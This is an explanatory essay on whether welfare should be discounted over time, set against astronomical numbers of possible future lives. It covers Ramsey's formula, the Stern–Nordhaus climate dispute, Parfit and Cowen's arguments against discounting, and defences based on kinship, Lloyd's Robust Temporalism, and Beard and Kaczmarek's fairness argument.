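# Discounting distant times and places in ethics on an astronomical scale

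## What a discount rate is and why scale makes it decisive

Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight because it is further away, usually in time. A government that weighs the cost of a sea wall today against the floods it will prevent in 2100 usually scales down the future damage before comparing the two, and economists have standard methods for deciding by how much. Philosophers also ask whether welfare itself should be discounted, so that a person's happiness or suffering counts for less because that person lives in another century or a distant part of the universe. The answer makes a modest difference over a few decades, but over the millions or billions of years that humanity might last, it can determine whether the future matters more than everything alive today or hardly at all.

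A discount weight is the number, usually between 0 and 1, by which one multiplies a benefit at a given time or place before adding it to a total. A discount rate is the speed at which that weight falls, per year or per unit of distance. If the rate is constant, and δ (the Greek letter delta) stands for it, the weight after t years is

w(t) = e^(−δt)

where e is about 2.718. The weight shrinks by the same proportion every year, so it halves at regular intervals: every 23 years at a rate of 3%, every 69 years at 1%, every 693 years at 0.1%. Many economists write 1/(1 + δ)^t instead, which gives much the same numbers at low rates over a few centuries. Nothing forces weights to follow this curve (they could drop quickly and then level off, for instance), but it is the standard one, and most of the dispute takes it for granted.

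### Goods and welfare

People who argue about "the discount rate" are often arguing about two different rates. The consumption discount rate, r, is the rate at which extra goods count for less later, for any reason. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which welfare itself counts for less only because it comes later. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey connected the two in 1928, in a formula that Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, writes as

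r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) is the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar does 2^(−η) times as much good as before, which is half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

The formula comes from multiplying two weights. An extra dollar in year t gets the weight e^(−δt) because it comes later, and the weight e^(−ηgt) because its recipient has had t years of growth. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the dollar's weight falls at the rate δ + ηg.

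So someone can discount goods without discounting welfare. If δ is zero, η is 1 and growth (g) is 2%, then r is 2%. A dollar in 2126 then counts for about a seventh of a dollar now, because its recipient will probably be richer, but a toothache in 2126 counts as much as a toothache now. If people were getting poorer, g would be negative, and with δ still at zero, an extra dollar would count for more later than it does today.

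The best-known dispute over these numbers is about climate policy. The Stern Review of 2006, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, called for deep and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who built the widely used climate-economy model DICE, favoured a slower start. Mogensen traces the disagreement mainly to discounting. Stern rejected pure time preference as ethically indefensible and set δ at 0.1% only to account for the yearly risk of human extinction. Nordhaus used 1.5%. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), the Stern Review set η at 1, while Nordhaus set it at 2 in the 2007 version of DICE and at 1.45 in the 2016 version.

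The table gives everyone the same growth rate, the Stern Review's long-run figure of 1.3% a year, to show the effect of the parameters alone.

| Parameters | δ | η | r at 1.3% growth | Weight of goods after 100 years | Weight of goods after 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Nordhaus, DICE-2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Nordhaus, DICE-2016 | 1.5% | 1.45 | 3.4% | 0.034 | 0.001 |

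With Stern's values, it is worth spending about $247,000 today to prevent a million dollars of flood damage a century from now. With Nordhaus's 2007 values, it is worth spending about $17,000. Their discount rates differ by 2.7 percentage points, of which 1.4 come from δ and 1.3 from η, so only about half of the gap is a disagreement about whether later welfare counts for less. These figures depend on economic growth. At 2% growth a year, the same parameters give discount rates of 2.1% for Stern and 5.5% for Nordhaus.

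A high discount rate on goods is poor evidence of a high δ, because much of the rate can reflect risk. In the latest version of Nordhaus's model, presented in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) arrive at a near-term rate of 4.5% a year, declining over time. They start from a risk-free return of 2% and add 2.5 points because investments in cutting emissions share some of the risks of the wider economy.

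They also ran the model at several constant rates to see how much the choice affects the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted value of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. For a ton emitted in 2020, the cost was $32 at 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. Other models gave similar estimates at the same discount rate.

Expert opinion clusters near the lower end of that range, but experts still disagree widely about this influential number. A 2018 survey by Drupp and colleagues found a median recommended rate for goods of 2% and a mean of 2.27%, with a standard deviation of 1.62 points. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a near-term rate of 2% in 2023, and *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) follows the agency, letting the rate vary with forecasts of growth. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which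 extends DICE, runs the model with both Stern's values and those of DICE-2016 because the choice remains so contested.

For the very long run, δ is the most important parameter. The term ηg concerns the value of an extra dollar to someone who may be richer than people are now. It has no bearing on how much a whole life is worth, or on whether it matters that a person in the year 12,000 exists and is happy. Any discount applied to lives merely because they are far off comes from δ.

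### Adding up a world

Discounting presupposes what philosophers call aggregation, which is judging an outcome by summing the value of its parts. They call the parts locations. A location can be a person, a generation or a region of space and time, depending on the problem. If location i has value v(i) and weight w(i), the outcome is worth the sum of w(i) × v(i) over all locations. Impartiality here means giving equal amounts of welfare equal weight wherever they occur, which is the same as setting every weight to 1.

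Suppose one policy gives three successive generations welfare of 10, 10 and 30, and another gives them 20, 10 and 5. Under impartial aggregation, the first policy is better, by 50 to 35. If each generation instead gets half the weight of the one before, the first policy scores 10 + 5 + 7.5 = 22.5 and the second scores 20 + 5 + 1.25 = 26.25. The ranking reverses even though the welfare levels are the same.

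Many ethical theories don't aggregate in this way, or they add other considerations such as rights or fairness. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of present actions is their effect on the far future. They adopt the simple sum as a working assumption, then argue that their conclusion survives several departures from it. Their argument depends in large part on how many people they expect the far future to contain.

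### How many people the future could hold

A common estimate of the number of future lives on Earth assumes a population of one billion, lifespans of a hundred years, and another billion years in which Earth remains habitable. That makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10^16 lives. About 10^11 people have been born so far, so on these assumptions there would be about 100,000 future lives for every person born to date. The assumed population is conservative, at about an eighth of today's, but the duration is generous, since a typical mammal species lasts around a million years.

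Space settlement would enormously increase the number of possible future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That gives 10^16 lives per planet, the same as the figure for Earth alone. With about 10^20 stars in reach of ships travelling at 99% of the speed of light, the total is around 10^35 lives.

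Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*, which multiplies a best guess at how long civilisation lasts by a conservative guess at how many lives it can support per century. "Digital life" means conscious minds that run on computers. Such minds could live in more environments than biological ones and turn energy into experience more efficiently.

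| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

These are estimates of how many people could live, and they depend heavily on their assumptions. Newberry's estimate for the Milky Way alone, without digital life, is ten times Bostrom's for all the galaxies in reach, because Newberry assumes that civilisation lasts ten trillion years and that people live far more densely. Weighing the scenarios together, Newberry estimates about 10^30 lives, but warns that part of the work goes beyond established research and rests on simplifying assumptions.

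The expected number of future lives is an average that weights each scenario by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill point out that very large scenarios can dominate this average even when they are improbable. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives, far more than any Earth-bound scenario would add even if it were nearly certain. Whether such small probabilities should carry so much weight is a separate dispute, but if one accepts the average and gives all lives equal weight, the far future dominates the sum.

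### What a constant rate does to those numbers

Here is the weight of one life at three values of δ.

| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 9 × 10^-14 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10^-44 | 5 × 10^-131 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10^-435 | 10^-4343 | 10^-13029 |

The top row looks like an ordinary policy disagreement. By the bottom row, even Stern's 0.1% has wiped out the largest population in Newberry's scenarios several hundred orders of magnitude over. (Stern meant that figure as a risk of extinction, so a low weight after a million years would reflect a low chance that anyone is there. The arithmetic is the same.)

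Exponential discounting can make even a very large future population count for less than one person alive today. At an annual discount rate of δ, one life today outweighs N lives that are more than ln(N)/δ years away, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 1% a year, that threshold is about 3,700 years for 10^16 lives and about 10,400 years for 10^45 lives. Making the future population 10^29 times larger therefore extends the threshold by less than 7,000 years.

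Suppose the world produces the same amount of welfare every year, forever. The weights e^(−δt) add up to 1/δ over all future time, so the entire future is worth 1/δ years of present welfare. That is 1,000 years at a rate of 0.1%, 100 years at 1% and about 33 years at 3%. Without discounting, a steady future of a million years is worth a million years of present welfare, so raising the rate from 0% to 1% divides its value by 10,000.

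Most of the value that remains after discounting is in the near future. At 1%, the first century accounts for 63% of it. Everything after the first thousand years, no matter how long it lasts, is worth 0.0045 years of present welfare, or about 40 hours. A planner using that rate would accept the end of all welfare a thousand years from now to spare the present world the loss of two days' worth. At 0.1%, the same period is worth 368 years.

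The 1/δ result assumes that welfare stays constant, so it doesn't hold if people expand fast enough. By Newberry's figures, a settled Solar System supports a billion times as many lives per century as Earth does. If people filled it within a thousand years and it stayed full, that future would be worth about 45,000 times the steady Earth-bound one, even at 1%. The advantage disappears if filling it takes longer than about 2,100 years. For the Milky Way the limit is about 3,500 years, which is impossible to meet because the centre of the galaxy is some 26,000 light-years away. A life that begins 26,000 years from now has a weight of about 10^-113. A planner with a δ of 1% could therefore care a great deal about settling the Solar System soon, but would have no reason to care about the galaxy.

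### Two questions about discounting

The 1/δ result bears on a moral question and a mathematical one, which are easily confused. The moral question is whether a person's welfare should count for less because it comes later or lies further away. Stern answered no, and the numbers above show what answering yes would imply. The mathematical question is how to compare totals that may be infinite. If a world produces constant welfare forever, its undiscounted total is infinite, but its discounted total is 1/δ years' worth. Some people therefore defend discounting as something we must accept if we want totals that can be compared at all.

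The need for a finite total doesn't justify discount rates like 1% or 1.5%, though someone who rejects discounting on moral grounds could still worry that an endless future requires it. This problem doesn't arise for a finite future, however large, because even 10^45 lives add up to a finite number at equal weights. If the future is endless and welfare is constant, any positive rate makes the total finite. At a millionth of one per cent a year, the endless future is worth 100 million times as much as the present year.

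## The argument for counting welfare equally at all times

The moral case for setting δ at zero fits in three lines.

1. If one person's welfare gets less weight than an equal amount of someone else's, there must be a morally relevant difference between the two cases.
2. A difference in date is not a morally relevant difference.
3. So equal amounts of welfare get equal weight, whenever they occur.

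Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, quotes the political theorist Simon Caney's version of the argument, which compares a person's place in time to their race, gender and class. A government may favour people because they are needier or more deserving, but not because of their race, which has no bearing on what they deserve. Caney finds a person's place in time equally arbitrary.

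The first premise requires only that there be a reason for unequal weights. The argument depends almost entirely on the second, which someone who already believes that later welfare counts for less will deny. The analogy with race won't persuade someone who thinks time is different. Defenders of the argument have therefore spent most of their effort examining whether any of the proposed reasons for discounting is really about time.

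The conclusion is about how much welfare counts in the value of an outcome, and it leaves open how much any particular person has to care about that welfare. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek agree that it would be absurd to think present welfare simply better than future welfare. They still defend caring less about the future, much as a parent can care more about her own child without believing that her child's happiness is worth more than a stranger's. Time preference also depends on distance from the person choosing, which makes it a relation, more like kinship than race. A defender of discounting can use this argument, but must then give up the claim that welfare is worth less because it comes later.

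### From Sidgwick to Caney

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the argument its classic form in *The Methods of Ethics*. He held that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people exist cannot affect the value of their happiness. He allowed giving future people less weight only to the extent that our effects on them are more uncertain.

Two Cambridge economists also proposed explanations for why people discount anyway. Arthur Pigou thought that people undervalue their own future pleasures because their "telescopic faculty" is defective, and he wanted the state to give the future some protection from this irrationality. Ramsey, in his 1928 paper on saving, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination".

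Ramsey may not have held this view very firmly. In a talk from 1925, printed in 1931 after his death, he described a picture of the world drawn in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time, saying that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Beard and Kaczmarek, who draw attention to the passage, suggest that Ramsey may have borrowed the 1928 principle from the prevailing view of his day to give his mathematics a coherent moral footing. The talk is weak evidence of his views on policy, since it describes how the universe felt to him, and a person can feel little about a distant death and still think it matters. Still, neither side should rely on his authority.

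Psychologists do find that people imagine their own future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones, but opponents of discounting probably can't dismiss the practice as a failure of imagination. Lloyd describes a case in which someone can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 strangers in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 strangers in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed it with would stop the first, and it is hard to see why they would picture those 5,000 more vividly, especially if the two groups live in much the same way. Lloyd also cites a survey in which people who discounted their own future more steeply discounted society's future less. The three-line argument doesn't depend on this diagnosis, however.

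Derek Parfit took up the argument in the early 1980s. Broome (1992) brought it into climate economics in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, arguing that a universal point of view has to treat all times alike. It is now close to orthodoxy among moral philosophers. Lloyd, who rejects it, lists about two dozen writers who accept it. Mogensen also notes the broad agreement, but suggests that it may come from neglecting agent-relative reasons, which one person can have and another lack, such as a parent's reason to put her own child first.

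### The Cleopatra example

In 1992 Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen published the fullest statement of the case, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They ask readers to imagine turning twenty-one and learning that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert.

Cleopatra died in 30 BC, 2,055 years before 2026. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life in her time counts as much as e^(0.01 × 2,055) lives today, or about 840 million. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, the figure is 24 trillion, more than 200 times the number of people who have ever been born. Even Stern's 0.1% gives about eight. An adviser to Cleopatra who used the 1% rate would have valued eighty years of life today the same as about three seconds of equally good life in Alexandria, so the pleasure of one dessert for her could have outweighed a whole life today.

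δ runs forward from the moment of choice, so discounting doesn't require anyone today to rate Cleopatra's contemporaries above their own. This doesn't help defenders of discounting much, because the adviser was choosing in 30 BC. At the 1% rate, the adviser would have been right to let 800 million people die in 2026 to save one Egyptian. Anyone who thinks the adviser would have been wrong has to explain why a planner in 2026 may let as many people die in 4081 to save one person today.

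The example is an objection only to discount rates that stay positive for a very long time. Someone who discounts welfare a little over the first few generations and then holds its weight constant can also call the adviser's choice monstrous.

### Separating time from what goes with it

Most people who defend a discount rate don't think that dates matter in themselves. They have some other consideration in mind, and Cowen and Parfit ask whether it really varies regularly with time. Parfit had already done this for six such considerations in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), a short piece on public projects. If the consideration only tends to accompany lateness, an annual percentage rate misdescribes the moral view behind it and gives wrong answers when one occurs without the other. Parfit was attacking rates that governments used. According to *Philosophical Origins of the Social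 Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, a 1972 rule required US federal agencies to discount at 10% in all their cost-benefit analyses.

Forecasts about the distant future are often less reliable, and Parfit agrees that an unlikely harm should count for less than a certain one. But that is a reason to multiply the harm by its probability, and predictions don't become less likely to be true at a fixed rate each year. Some become more likely. If engineers bury nuclear waste in canisters that corrode, a given canister is more likely to have leaked by the year 5000 than by 2100. Discounting for time would shrink the estimated harm while the chance of a leak grows. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that where the risk is human extinction, the disagreement is partly about terminology, since a constant yearly risk shrinks expected welfare in the same way that a constant δ would.

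The argument from opportunity cost starts from the fact that money received early can earn a return. This is a good reason to prefer a million dollars now to a million in ten years, but it doesn't apply to benefits that nobody can invest. Parfit's example is an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. People would have enjoyed the countryside every year, and they can't invest next year's enjoyment to get more later, so the return on capital is no reason to count later enjoyment for less.

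A harder case is a policy that risks causing genetic deformities. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a deformity next year counts about six times as much as one in twenty years. (Parfit's text has ten times.) Suppose that $100,000 would compensate each affected child. Providing that sum for a child born in twenty years costs about $15,000 today, against $91,000 for a child born next year. The later deformity is much cheaper to compensate, but it is just as bad for the child. If the government won't pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost is irrelevant. An official who has already included it in a discount rate is likely to miss this.

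Parfit accepts that future people may well be richer, and that this can make a benefit to them matter less, either because an extra dollar does less for them or because fairness favours the worse off. Both reasons depend on wealth, but a time discount also lowers the weight of the welfare of those people in 2150 who will be poorer than most people now. Cowen (2007) points out in *Caring about the Distant Future* that economists can weight income explicitly and do not need a separate rate for time. The ηg term in Ramsey's formula already makes part of this adjustment for income.

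Beard and Kaczmarek answer that fairness also depends on who else could help. The poor of 2150 may live among people far richer than any billionaire today, and those people could relieve their poverty at much less sacrifice. This seems right, and it is a reason to leave some future problems to the future. But that reason no longer holds once growth stops, and a fixed δ would still give less weight to the welfare of people who were poorer than their ancestors.

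Parfit treats the limits of sacrifice in the same way. If no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, that limits what morality can demand. It is not a reason to prevent a small catastrophe soon instead of a large one in the distant future when preventing either would take the same sacrifice. He grants that people may put their own children first, but he expects any such priority to level off after a few generations and not to apply to grave harms.

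Parfit's reply to the argument from democracy is his least satisfying. Many voters care less about the distant future, and some economists think a government that disregards this is being authoritarian. Parfit separates the question of whether a community would be justified in discounting from the question of whether its government should overrule it if it wants to. He sets the argument from democracy aside because it bears only on the second question. That is reasonable in ethics, but officials use a social discount rate when they spend public money, so a finance ministry has to answer the second question too.

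The best defence of discounting is that officials may not impose a δ of zero, even if that is the right value. They hold their power on behalf of citizens, who disagree about ethics. An official who is certain of the right view about religion still should not enact it, and the same applies to discounting. On this view, the public should debate the ethics of discounting, and until that debate changes people's minds, the ministry should use the rate its citizens favour.

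That reply is a strong objection to a ministry acting alone, but a weaker defence of the majority's choice. A majority has the most authority over its own affairs, and most of the people whom discounting disadvantages have no vote. Some do, however. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that generations overlap. With a δ of 3% and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Giving a grandmother four times the weight of a granddaughter who votes in the same election is hard to reconcile with equal citizenship. The ministry would also need to know which rate its citizens favour, and that has proved very hard to find out.

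### What the public thinks

Early researchers asked people to choose between hypothetical life-saving programmes and concluded that the public discounts future lives heavily. In 2003 Shane Frederick gave 401 people different versions of the question, and the results varied greatly with the wording. Lloyd reports the four versions below, and the last column gives the δ that each answer would imply if only time affected it.

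| Question | Answer | Implied δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does a death from pollution in 100 years compare with one next year? | 64% said they were equally bad | Zero |
| How many lives saved in 100 years would match 100 saved this year? | Median of 324 | About 1.2% |
| 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, or 100 now and 50 in 25 years? | 54% chose 100 and 50 | Above 0.8% |
| 300 lives in this generation and none in the next two, or 100 in each? | 80% chose 100 in each | Below zero |

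No single discount rate fits these answers. Frederick suspected that when people are asked to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later, they infer that later lives should count for less. He also thought that respondents might doubt that a programme would achieve its promised results a century later. Either effect would raise the figure of 324 even if respondents cared no less about future people.

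Caney took the 64% and the 80% as signs that the public is less keen on discounting than economists assume. Lloyd disputes both inferences, arguing that people who call two deaths equally bad are comparing the value of outcomes and can still believe that the duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger. Lloyd also argues that the preference for saving 100 in each generation may only show that people like to spread benefits equally. The arithmetic supports this second point, because both programmes save 300 lives and someone with a δ of zero would have no preference between them.

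Lloyd concludes that Frederick's data on balance favour the view that people discount, though he warns against drawing firm conclusions from one study. But if the 64% were judging value, as he suggests, then most of them agreed with the impartiality argument, which is about value. That leaves Lloyd with a claim about duty, which would need separate support.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) report that people consistently feel less concern and responsibility for others the further away those others live. The Conversation (2026) describes a survey in which Americans looked at a list of the present generation and the next fifty, each lasting 25 years, and marked which ones fell within their moral circle. On average they went about 28 generations ahead, or 700 years. But someone could truthfully mark a generation 700 years away while giving each life in it a weight of only 0.0009, which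 is what a 1% annual discount rate implies.

People who care about the future also don't reliably support policies to protect it. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues found in *How much do we value future generations* that most people in four countries say they care about future generations, and that many would accept a somewhat lower standard of living to improve future lives. But many of the same respondents opposed government action to reduce global warming or the national debt. An official who wanted to follow the public's δ could defend almost any figure from zero to a few per cent.

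### What economists and philosophers think

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, identified 627 people who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and analysed responses from 197 of them. They asked the experts for each part of Ramsey's formula separately, including δ itself, as advice to an international organisation on projects lasting more than a century.

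Of the 180 respondents who gave a figure for δ, more chose zero than any other value, and 38% chose a rate between zero and 0.1%. But the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and one answer was 8%. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the "broad consensus" for a rate at or near zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had described in 2014.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the same questions. They found only 46 with relevant publications, of whom 29 took part and 14 gave a value for δ. The median was 0.075%, significantly lower than the economists' 0.5%, though a few philosophers gave high figures. Fourteen answers are too few for the exact median to mean much. About half of the philosophers refused to give any figures, and many were uneasy with the whole method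 of adding up discounted welfare.

Their comments show more of the disagreement than the median does. One rejected pure time discounting outright. Another mostly accepted Cowen and Parfit's case, but thought it permissible, and often obligatory, to give more weight to people who are "nearer and dearer". A third commented on η instead of δ, and wanted it to be zero for wrongful harms such as climate change and 1.5 for everything else. With η at zero, the greater wealth of future people is no reason to discount a harm done to them. Across both fields, the most common reason experts gave for a positive δ was the risk of extinction. Some positive answers therefore come from people who think later welfare counts fully if anyone is there to have it, so the medians overstate support for pure time preference.

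The two groups nevertheless recommended the same average discount rate for goods, 2.27%. The median philosopher had a lower δ but a higher η (1.25 rather than 1), and these differences roughly cancel when growth is positive. When Nesje and colleagues ran both pairs of medians through an updated version of DICE, the social cost of carbon was $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists, with nearly identical warming by 2100.

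The cancelling depends on growth and applies only to goods. The value of lives in the far future is discounted by δ alone, so the philosophers' median gives a life 1,000 years from now about 70 times as much weight as the economists' median does, and a life 10,000 years from now about 3 × 10^18 times as much.

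## Discounting based on special ties to nearer generations

The philosopher in Nesje and colleagues' survey who wanted to favour "nearer and dearer" people appealed to agent-relative reasons. If two girls are drowning, each girl's parents have such a reason to save their own daughter, though both lives matter equally.

Mogensen uses this point against Caney, who argues that a person's place in time cannot lower their moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have lower moral status or that everyone should share his preference. Someone could likewise care more about nearer generations while granting that all generations have equal status. To justify a positive δ this way, a defender of discounting must identify a relationship between present and future people that weakens with distance in time and is important enough to guide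 public policy.

Our special ties to nearer generations might make discounting a duty, or they might only permit it, leaving a government free to choose a δ of zero. The ties might depend on time itself or on something that usually accompanies time. In the second case, Cowen and Parfit's objection to annual rates applies.

### Discounting for kinship

The most familiar proposal appeals to family. The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, and most people think that parents should put their own children first and that grandparents may favour their grandchildren, though less strongly. If this partiality keeps weakening as relatives become more distant, each generation has a somewhat weaker claim on us than the one before. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship, and leaves open how much biology matters. Stern thought it was the only ethical argument for a positive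 δ that had "some traction".

Parfit gave two reasons, in less than a page of *Reasons and Persons*, why the idea couldn't support a standard discount rate. The first was that special relationships make no moral difference when someone inflicts a grave harm. A father may spend more on his son's education than on a stranger's, but it is no more acceptable for him to poison the stranger than his son.

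Mogensen replies that special relationships clearly do matter to the ethics of harm. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but would think it wrong, or at least much harder to justify, if the one were their own child. He adds that a large climate policy changes who is born. A few centuries from now, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under a different policy, and on some accounts of harm, the policy has therefore harmed none of them. Mogensen suggests that it is hard to put special emphasis on inflicting harm in such cases, though he doesn't deny that these people's suffering would matter.

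The trolley example shows that a parent has an extra reason not to kill her own child, but Mogensen needs more than that. It doesn't show that she may kill a stranger to make her child better off, which is closer to what a generation does when it emits carbon for its own benefit and its children's. Kinship could therefore justify preventing a nearer disaster before an equally bad later one without justifying a policy that causes the later one. Lloyd reports that most people who share his sympathy for discounting would also discount the duty not to inflict harm, and some of them would discount it more steeply than the duty to save. He doesn't try to settle whether they are right.

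Parfit's second objection was that discounting has to level off. Family ties add to the concern we owe everyone, so even a distant descendant can't count for less than a stranger. If a stranger has 1% of the weight of a member of the present generation, and the extra concern for descendants halves every 25 years, the discount rate δ is about 2.7% at first and 2.4% after a century, but only 0.24% after 250 years and less than 0.0003% after 500. Mogensen agrees that the rate must fall in this way but denies that this is a defect.

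Mogensen also turns Parfit's point into a test for any proposed weight. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, compounded annually, the welfare of someone living 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710. If that person is our descendant, using this weight means valuing one of us above 1,710 strangers alive today. He finds this excessively clannish and suggests the weight should never drop below 1/500.

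Kinship also seems to apply to too few people. Climate change will mainly hurt people in poorer countries, most of whom have no family connection to today's Europeans. A Dane choosing between helping Bangladeshis now and in 2150 is equally unrelated to both groups, so kinship gives her no reason to discount. And since people have different relatives, economists would have no single δ to put into a model.

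Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole can have reasons that no individual has. In his example, Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are drowning. The two mothers can save exactly two of them, and only by working together. Hiroko has no reason of her own to prefer Nikki to Zoya, and Nadezhda has none to prefer Kasei to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. In the same way, everyone now alive may together have most reason to favour the next generation, because it consists of their children. From this standpoint no future person is a stranger, and a single schedule of weights makes sense. Mogensen calls this global collectivism.

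He admits that the idea needs work. A crowd of eight billion people has no procedure for making decisions, and it can't simply inherit its members' reasons, because the crowd itself isn't anyone's parent. The drowning case is also persuasive partly because neither mother can save anyone alone. A climate treaty is similar, but a philanthropist or a single government choosing how to spend its own money may not be, in which case the limits on kinship would apply again.

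Global collectivism doesn't permit lower weights either. The world community just happens to include everyone alive today, which is why it has no present strangers. If explorers found human beings on another planet tomorrow, we would owe them something, and the discovery shouldn't change how much our descendants matter. What we would owe strangers therefore still limits how much we may discount our descendants.

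Discounting for kinship depends on family distance, which time tracks roughly, and is mostly optional. People may give their own welfare more weight than their descendants', but they may also make sacrifices for their descendants. Mogensen thinks people must give nearer descendants some priority over later ones, but much less than they are permitted to give. A parent is permitted, but not obliged, to buy her child an expensive present instead of giving the money to children in extreme poverty, which could mean weighting her own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times more heavily. A government could therefore meet its obligations with a δ only slightly above zero.

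### Robust Temporalism

Lloyd defends a stronger view, which he calls Robust Temporalism. It holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and sometimes requires us to save fewer people sooner rather than more people later. He distinguishes this from the views of Mogensen and the political theorist Avner de-Shalit, in which time is a proxy for something else. De-Shalit thinks we owe more to nearer people insofar as they belong to the same moral community as us.

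In Lloyd's main example, Bunker, a woman trapped underground for life must choose which of two missiles to disarm. One will hit a town of 5,000 in five days, and the other will hit a town of 6,000 in seventy years. The judgement that she should save the first town requires an average discount rate of only 0.26% a year. Because that rate is so low, a slight suspicion that somebody else might disarm the second missile in the meantime would produce the same judgement, so the case is weak evidence that time itself matters.

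Lloyd also suggests why time might matter. He defines a person's region of moral concern as every place and time that she could still affect. This excludes the past and events so far away that even a signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late to affect them. Nobody can have a duty to influence anything outside their region. The region of the woman in the bunker overlaps heavily with the one the first town's residents will have in five days. She and those residents could all have duties concerning events in the next seventy years, which will be in the past by the time the second missile fires. Lloyd suggests that sharing a moral burden in this way is a relationship like friendship or shared nationality, and that it strengthens the duty to help.

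The overlap is hard to measure, and Lloyd says he doesn't yet know how to define it. If the future is endless, everyone's region is infinite. If it is finite but long, the difference between the two towns almost disappears. For example, if time ends in a billion years and we ignore the expansion of the universe, the region that the second town's residents can affect is smaller than the woman's by less than one part in three million. A difference that small can't justify letting an extra thousand people die. Another measure might give more weight to the next few decades, but Lloyd would have to justify that without assuming that nearness in time matters.

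Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that a shared burden creates a special tie. In one of their examples, George can rescue either his ex-wife Jane or their daughter Judy from a fire. George and Jane share duties to their children, the family dog and the maid, but Judy doesn't share that set of duties. If shared duties strengthened George's obligation to Jane, he might have to save Jane and leave Judy, which seems preposterous. Lloyd avoids this by counting everything that people could affect rather than their actual duties.

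Against that version, Beard and Kaczmarek point out that people alive today might have owned slaves and would then have owed them reparations. They find it absurd that this merely possible shared guilt should bring the present generation closer together. This second example is less effective, because Lloyd's regions contain events that people can still influence, not wrongs they might have committed. But it raises the question of why possible burdens should matter when actual ones don't.

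By definition, Robust Temporalism makes discounting a duty and bases it on time itself. Lloyd's argument supports a narrower view. Only moral agents have regions of concern, so the argument gives no reason to care more about an animal's suffering next year than about equal suffering in a thousand years. It also gives no reason to favour the spatially nearer of two people who would die at the same moment.

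### Fairness and the direction of time

Beard and Kaczmarek's own defence, published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024, starts from the fact that causes only work forwards in time. People alive now can still get help only from one another, while people in 2200 can get help from one another, from us and from everyone in between. Beard and Kaczmarek pair Lloyd's region of moral concern with a region of moral dependency, which contains everything that can affect how a person's life goes. People who live later depend on a larger region and can affect a smaller one.

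Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate the point with a mining disaster. Shafts A and B each hold trapped miners and others who can still move. A narrow tunnel lets people pass from A to B but not back. You are in shaft A and can help one person. Everyone's life matters equally, but the trapped miners in B can receive help from both shafts, while those in A can be helped only by people already there. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should care more about the miners in A. They hold that what matters most is that everyone receives an equal amount of care, which doesn't require each helper to care about everyone equally.

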